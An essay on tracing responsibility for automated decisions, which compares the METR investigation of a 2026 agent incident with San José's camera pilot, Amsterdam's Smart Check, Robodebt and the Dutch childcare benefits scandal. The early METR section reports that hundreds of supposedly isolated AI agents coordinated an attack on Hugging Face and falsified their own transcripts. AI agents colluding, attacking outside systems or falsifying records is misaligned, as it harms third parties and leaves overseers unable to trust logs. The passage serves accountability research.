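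*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) similarly argues that current logs tend to cover inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion about who had delegated what to whom. It proposes that logs also record transfers of authority, the points at which a person checked the work, and who owned the final decision. The paper presents this as an interpretation of Article 12, which seems optimistic because the article does not mention ownership of decisions and a regulator might well accept less. An organisation could still adopt the proposal without waiting for a regulator to require it.

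### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

The most detailed public attempt to trace agents after the event is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

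The investigators had a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. By matching the two, they could often tell which agent had written a message and which had read it. They identified the agent that started the board and another that handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agent runs had received work that led back to that coordinator.

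METR could do this only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts, and even these had gaps. METR estimates that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had deleted its own transcript, but it could not rule out that one had. Developers should therefore store logs where the agents can't alter them.

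The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents used one of the models involved in the incident.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. None of the investigation's seven questions was about which employees had designed the test or set the agents' permissions. The report does contain leads. Many agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and OpenAI had intentionally turned off certain safeguards on one model for the test. To find out who made those choices, an investigator would need approvals and permission records, because an agent's transcript shows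 only the conditions it started with.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent researchers in later investigations to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would address the cause. If the researchers traced the misbehaviour to one run, they could ask OpenAI who approved that run and what that person knew at the time.

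## What happens after the findings, and what has identified the people responsible?

METR could trace OpenAI's agents because OpenAI gave METR's investigators access. Most people who want to know who made a decision are not given such access, and some have had to wait for a newspaper story or a public inquiry. City governments in San José and Amsterdam changed or dropped a pilot fairly early, but national governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people for years before anyone questioned the ministers and officials under oath.

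### San José's street cameras

In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, directed staff to test whether software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove periodically through one district, and companies used the images to train their software. The software learned to detect potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles with people living in them.

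The city's digital privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with local community organisations and AIMLab, part of the research group Data & Society. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the software to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Residents asked whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. This question concerns the first decision point, the choice of goal.

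While the assessment was under way, the Guardian ran a front-page story about the pilot. After an angry public response, the city moved away from detecting lived-in vehicles and encampments and concentrated on road safety. Young and Kneese, who describe the assessment as their own group's work, think the article raised many of the same questions as the residents but was more successful in getting the city to respond. Their view is fairly convincing because it makes their own method look less effective. However, road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so it seems that the pressure to change came from the newspaper and at least part of the new plan came from the assessment.

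The assessors could not force the city to hand over evidence or act on what they found. Residents know that the council ordered the parking test, but Young and Kneese do not identify who decided that the software should also look for tents.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers checked every new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people with greater accuracy and save €2.4 million a year. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated what happened next and gave their account in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

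The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected and persuaded the city to drop some variables. In March 2022 the council asked for the whole experiment to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

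Somebody also had to choose what "fair" would mean. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
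| False positive rate | Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the first three measures the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and on the fourth it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Staff then reweighted past cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and most of the gap in that measure disappeared. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. When groups differ in how many of their applications need investigating, a developer can't equalise all these measures at once.

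From June to August 2023, the city tried the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, with about the same success rate. Lighthouse suggests that the threshold for flagging an application, a score of 0.56, was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

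In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Few of the documents in the earlier sections state so clearly who made a decision. He later explained that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council therefore acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, although it had learned of the project only that March and had never voted on it.

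Other decisions are harder to attribute. The journalists interviewed the pilot's manager, a policy adviser and a data scientist, but they say "the city" chose the fairness measure and do not identify who set the threshold. Smart Check's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists three assessments, including an IAMA, and gives a general email address as the contact.

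Press coverage does not seem to have stopped the system. The journalists asked for the files in January 2023, and the city complied immediately, but their investigation came out 18 months after Groot Wassink's announcement. Smart Check is therefore good evidence that an organisation's own tests can end a project, at least when a politician expects to have to defend it. A drawback of his decision was that the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

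### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule instead of machine learning. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly declared no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. If her employer reported the A$26,000 as income for the whole year, the software would divide it by 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 as her income in each. She would then appear to owe money for the 13 fortnights in which she had earned nothing.

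The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and officials knew this was a problem for the scheme before it began. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, traced what they did about it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

| Date | Document | What it contained about the law |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house advice at the Department of Social Services | Averaging might not be consistent with the law |
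| February 2015 | Minute to two ministers | The law would need to change |
| 20 February 2015 | The minute, signed by social services minister Scott Morrison | Agreement to develop the proposal and consider the necessary changes |
| 3 March 2015 | Draft proposal for Cabinet | No mention of averaging; no new law required |
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | The system's rules accurately captured the legal requirements |
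| August 2018 | Draft advice from outside solicitors | Averaging was not permissible |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General's advice | Averaging alone could not establish a debt |

The legal warning disappeared within eleven days. An auditor who had seen only the Cabinet proposal would have found a false document that looked complete.

The scheme then continued despite several outside checks. Officials gave the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, an untrue explanation of why they no longer needed a new law. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The consultancy PwC began a review in 2017, but the department told it that a presentation midway through was enough, and PwC never delivered the written report, according to The New Daily (2023). An auditor's independence does not prevent a client from declining unwelcome findings. Members of an appeals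 tribunal also set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish.

Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. The government later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. But the courts did not establish who was responsible. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as nil, hoping to end the proceedings. It settled the second with a declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government then settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start, so nobody had to testify.

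### What happened to the people whom the Royal Commission identified

Commissioner Catherine Holmes sent 380 notices demanding information or documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. She found that Morrison had misled Cabinet (Jose, *Australia inquiry says ex-PM Morrison misled cabinet on debt recovery scheme*). Morrison, prime minister from 2018 to 2022, rejected every adverse finding. Holmes did accept that his department should have warned him of possible legal problems, The New Daily reported. She also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and "chose to stay silent" (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

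In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people to other bodies. A public service inquiry then examined whether officials had broken their code of conduct, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people for corruption.

| Person | Conduct inquiry, 2024 | Anti-corruption findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, minister | Not covered, as a minister | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | 12 breaches | Not corrupt |
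| Renée Leon, a later head of Human Services | 13 breaches | Not among the six |
| Mark Withnell, senior official | No public finding by name | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, senior official | No public finding by name | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, senior officials | No public finding by name | Not corrupt |

The findings about Campbell differ because each body asked a different question and made its own assessment of the evidence. The conduct inquiry did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet, but it found that she had failed to obtain legal advice and had allowed a culture that kept problems from being properly considered. The Australian Public Service Commission said it could not punish either former department head. If they seek public service work within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked.

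The conduct inquiry found 72 more breaches by ten other current and former employees, whom the Australian Public Service Commission did not name. One of several reasons it gave was that people who would not have been dismissed for their breaches should not lose their present jobs because of publicity. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who still worked in the public service. Withholding the names seems fair to junior staff, but it means the public does not know which officials told colleagues not to consult people with relevant knowledge.

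The National Anti-Corruption Commission was more precise, finding that Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. These findings match two of the scheme's most important decision points. But the commission referred neither of them to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

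Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government released the sealed chapter in March 2026 and announced that all the investigations were over. Felicity de Somerville, who had lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Some front-line staff had raised concerns, and the inquiries criticised the senior people who had not listened. The blame did not fall on the nearest employees, unlike in Elish's moral crumple zones.

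### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, by the Pulitzer Center's count. It used an algorithm to create risk profiles, but much of the harm came from rules that people applied afterwards. Under the "all or nothing" approach, parents could have to repay a whole year's allowance because of a small mistake. Officials also acted against groups of parents knowing that some might have obeyed the law, and denied payment plans to those they judged malicious or grossly negligent.

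A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in 2020. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), the committee's report, traces what ministers knew and when, including letters to the social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher and briefings for Menno Snel, the junior finance minister. The committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. It also found that no leading politician or official had taken responsibility for the whole affair.

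The committee could compel witnesses, but ministries supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely, and they differed greatly in whether they recorded ministers' comments. The committee's remit also excluded lower-ranking officials and the use of nationality in risk profiles, which the data protection authority investigated separately. The 2020 inquiry therefore revealed much more about who had tolerated the harsh rules than about who had designed the algorithm.

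A second inquiry, into anti-fraud policy more broadly, held 40 public hearings in 2023. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blames all three branches of government for violating people's rights, and also cites budget cuts and incentives to find more fraud. These may well be the causes, but blaming all three branches comes close to the collective responsibility that Thompson warned against, because a claimant can't ask three branches of government to explain a letter.

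The political consequences were serious but short-lived. Snel had resigned in 2019, and Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party in January 2021. The whole government resigned the same month, after promising families at least €30,000 each, as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won the next election, and became secretary general of NATO in 2024.

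Criminal law went no further than in Australia, though for a different reason. In July 2022 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had discriminated from 2013 to 2019, but it ruled out a prosecution because the authority has criminal immunity as part of the state, according to a letter to parliament from two junior ministers (Van Rij and De Vries (2022), in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*). Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, reports a ruling that this immunity also covers officials whose conduct counts as the state's own.

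### What inquiries and courts can do that auditors can't

| | San José | Amsterdam | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unfinished assessment; council's instruction | Assessments, bias tests, register entry | Legal advice, signed minute, Cabinet proposal | Incomplete ministry records |
| Who could compel evidence | Not the assessors | Not the auditors; journalists used a records request | Royal Commission; anti-corruption commission | Parliamentary inquiries |
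| Decisions traced | Ordering the test; changing its scope | Fairness measure; stopping the pilot | Dropping the legal warning; misleading the Ombudsman | Tolerating harsh rules |
| People identified | The council, but no official | Groot Wassink, for stopping it | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers and senior officials, blamed largely as a group |
| What followed | Narrower pilot | Pilot ended | Refunds; findings against individuals; no prosecution referral | Resignations; compensation; no prosecution of the tax authority |

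An auditor usually has to accept the documents and witnesses that an organisation offers, but the Royal Commission could demand papers from several departments and compare them. Officials had told the Ombudsman that Human Services changed the scheme after the 2014 legal advice to let people correct their income data. This explanation would have sounded reasonable to anyone who had only the officials' word, but the commission established that the feature had been in the proposal from the beginning.

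Internal emails can show who knew about a problem, but careful officials leave things out of them. The Australian Public Service Commission criticised people for writing phrases such as "we need to discuss" so that they could later deny knowing something. An email like that shows only that a conversation took place, so investigators have to question the people who took part. Witnesses at a Dutch parliamentary inquiry must appear and can face perjury charges if they lie.

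These inquiries could also make findings about individuals. An auditor may report that a company's approval process is weak, but would rarely have the authority to conclude that a particular manager deceived a colleague. Courts can also make such findings, and can order an organisation to stop. But a government can avoid giving evidence by settling, as Robodebt's court cases showed.

Journalists have none of these powers. They obtained excellent material in Amsterdam because the city cooperated, but in other investigations Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar files. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have supplied false figures, although Lighthouse saw no sign of this. It also acknowledges that the city could not fully reproduce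 some of its own results.

### The cost of waiting for an inquiry

Robodebt's victims waited more than eight years after Morrison's signature for the Royal Commission's report, and eleven years for the corruption findings. By then the officials most responsible had often left their jobs, so most sanctions no longer applied to them. Dutch parents also waited, and the appeal court noted that any discrimination before 2016 was already too old to prosecute.

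The Royal Commission had a budget of about A$30 million, according to a briefing by Australia's financial regulator (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). Taxpayers also paid A$2.55 million towards the legal costs of the former prime ministers and ministers who testified (InQueensland (2023)). Smart Check, by comparison, cost Amsterdam an estimated €535,000, including Deloitte's fee. An inquiry on the scale of the Royal Commission would be too expensive for any government to hold for each of the 409 systems in Canada's register.

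Inquiries also depend on politics. Australia set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, three months after the coalition that had created Robodebt lost an election. A government has much less reason to investigate its own ministers. Even a strong report does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In March 2026, a Dutch parliamentary committee reminded the government of its promise to report every year on the 2024 recommendations, according to a note from the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry.

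### AI Now's objection to relying on audits

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that audits are a poor substitute for stronger measures. Its *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) objects that governments are rapidly adopting audits despite unresolved concerns. One concern is that audits can entrench the industry's power, because large companies can afford to comply, can influence the standards and can sell auditing tools to others. Passing an audit can also make a product look legitimate while lawmakers put off deciding whether to ban it or limit the company's power.

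The AI Now Institute also objects that audits burden those with the fewest resources. The institute's Sarah Myers West argued in 2023 that audit-centred policies would leave underfunded outsiders to police companies worth billions, which she called "a fairly weak foundation". People harmed by a system may have to find the evidence themselves.

Amsterdam's experience supports the second objection. Benefit recipients and their advocates attended three meetings, read the plans and gave the city a clear answer, and the city overruled them. The objection about industry power does not fit Amsterdam well, because city staff built the model, but it fits HireVue's use of a narrow audit in its publicity. It is difficult to know what audits displace, because lawmakers who could not require an audit might have banned a system or done nothing.

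Defenders of assessments can reply that delay is useful in itself. Young and Kneese recommend treating a slower timetable as a goal, because it gives staff time to reflect and to hear from the people affected. Amsterdam first tested its model on old applications, so it found the original bias before anyone was investigated because of it. Robodebt went into full operation in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of its pilots, even though these had shown that only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many of the rest would predictably have debts calculated by averaging.

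Assessments can also provide evidence for a later inquiry. Somebody had written down the legal warning in 2014 and repeated it in the minute that Morrison signed, so the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could show that the warning had disappeared. The Commission was the inquiry that did most to identify individuals, and among its 57 recommendations it called for standards for documenting important decisions and asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decision-making.

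As a direct remedy for what happened in those eleven days in 2015, it also recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law accompany every version of the proposal that officials circulate to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process.
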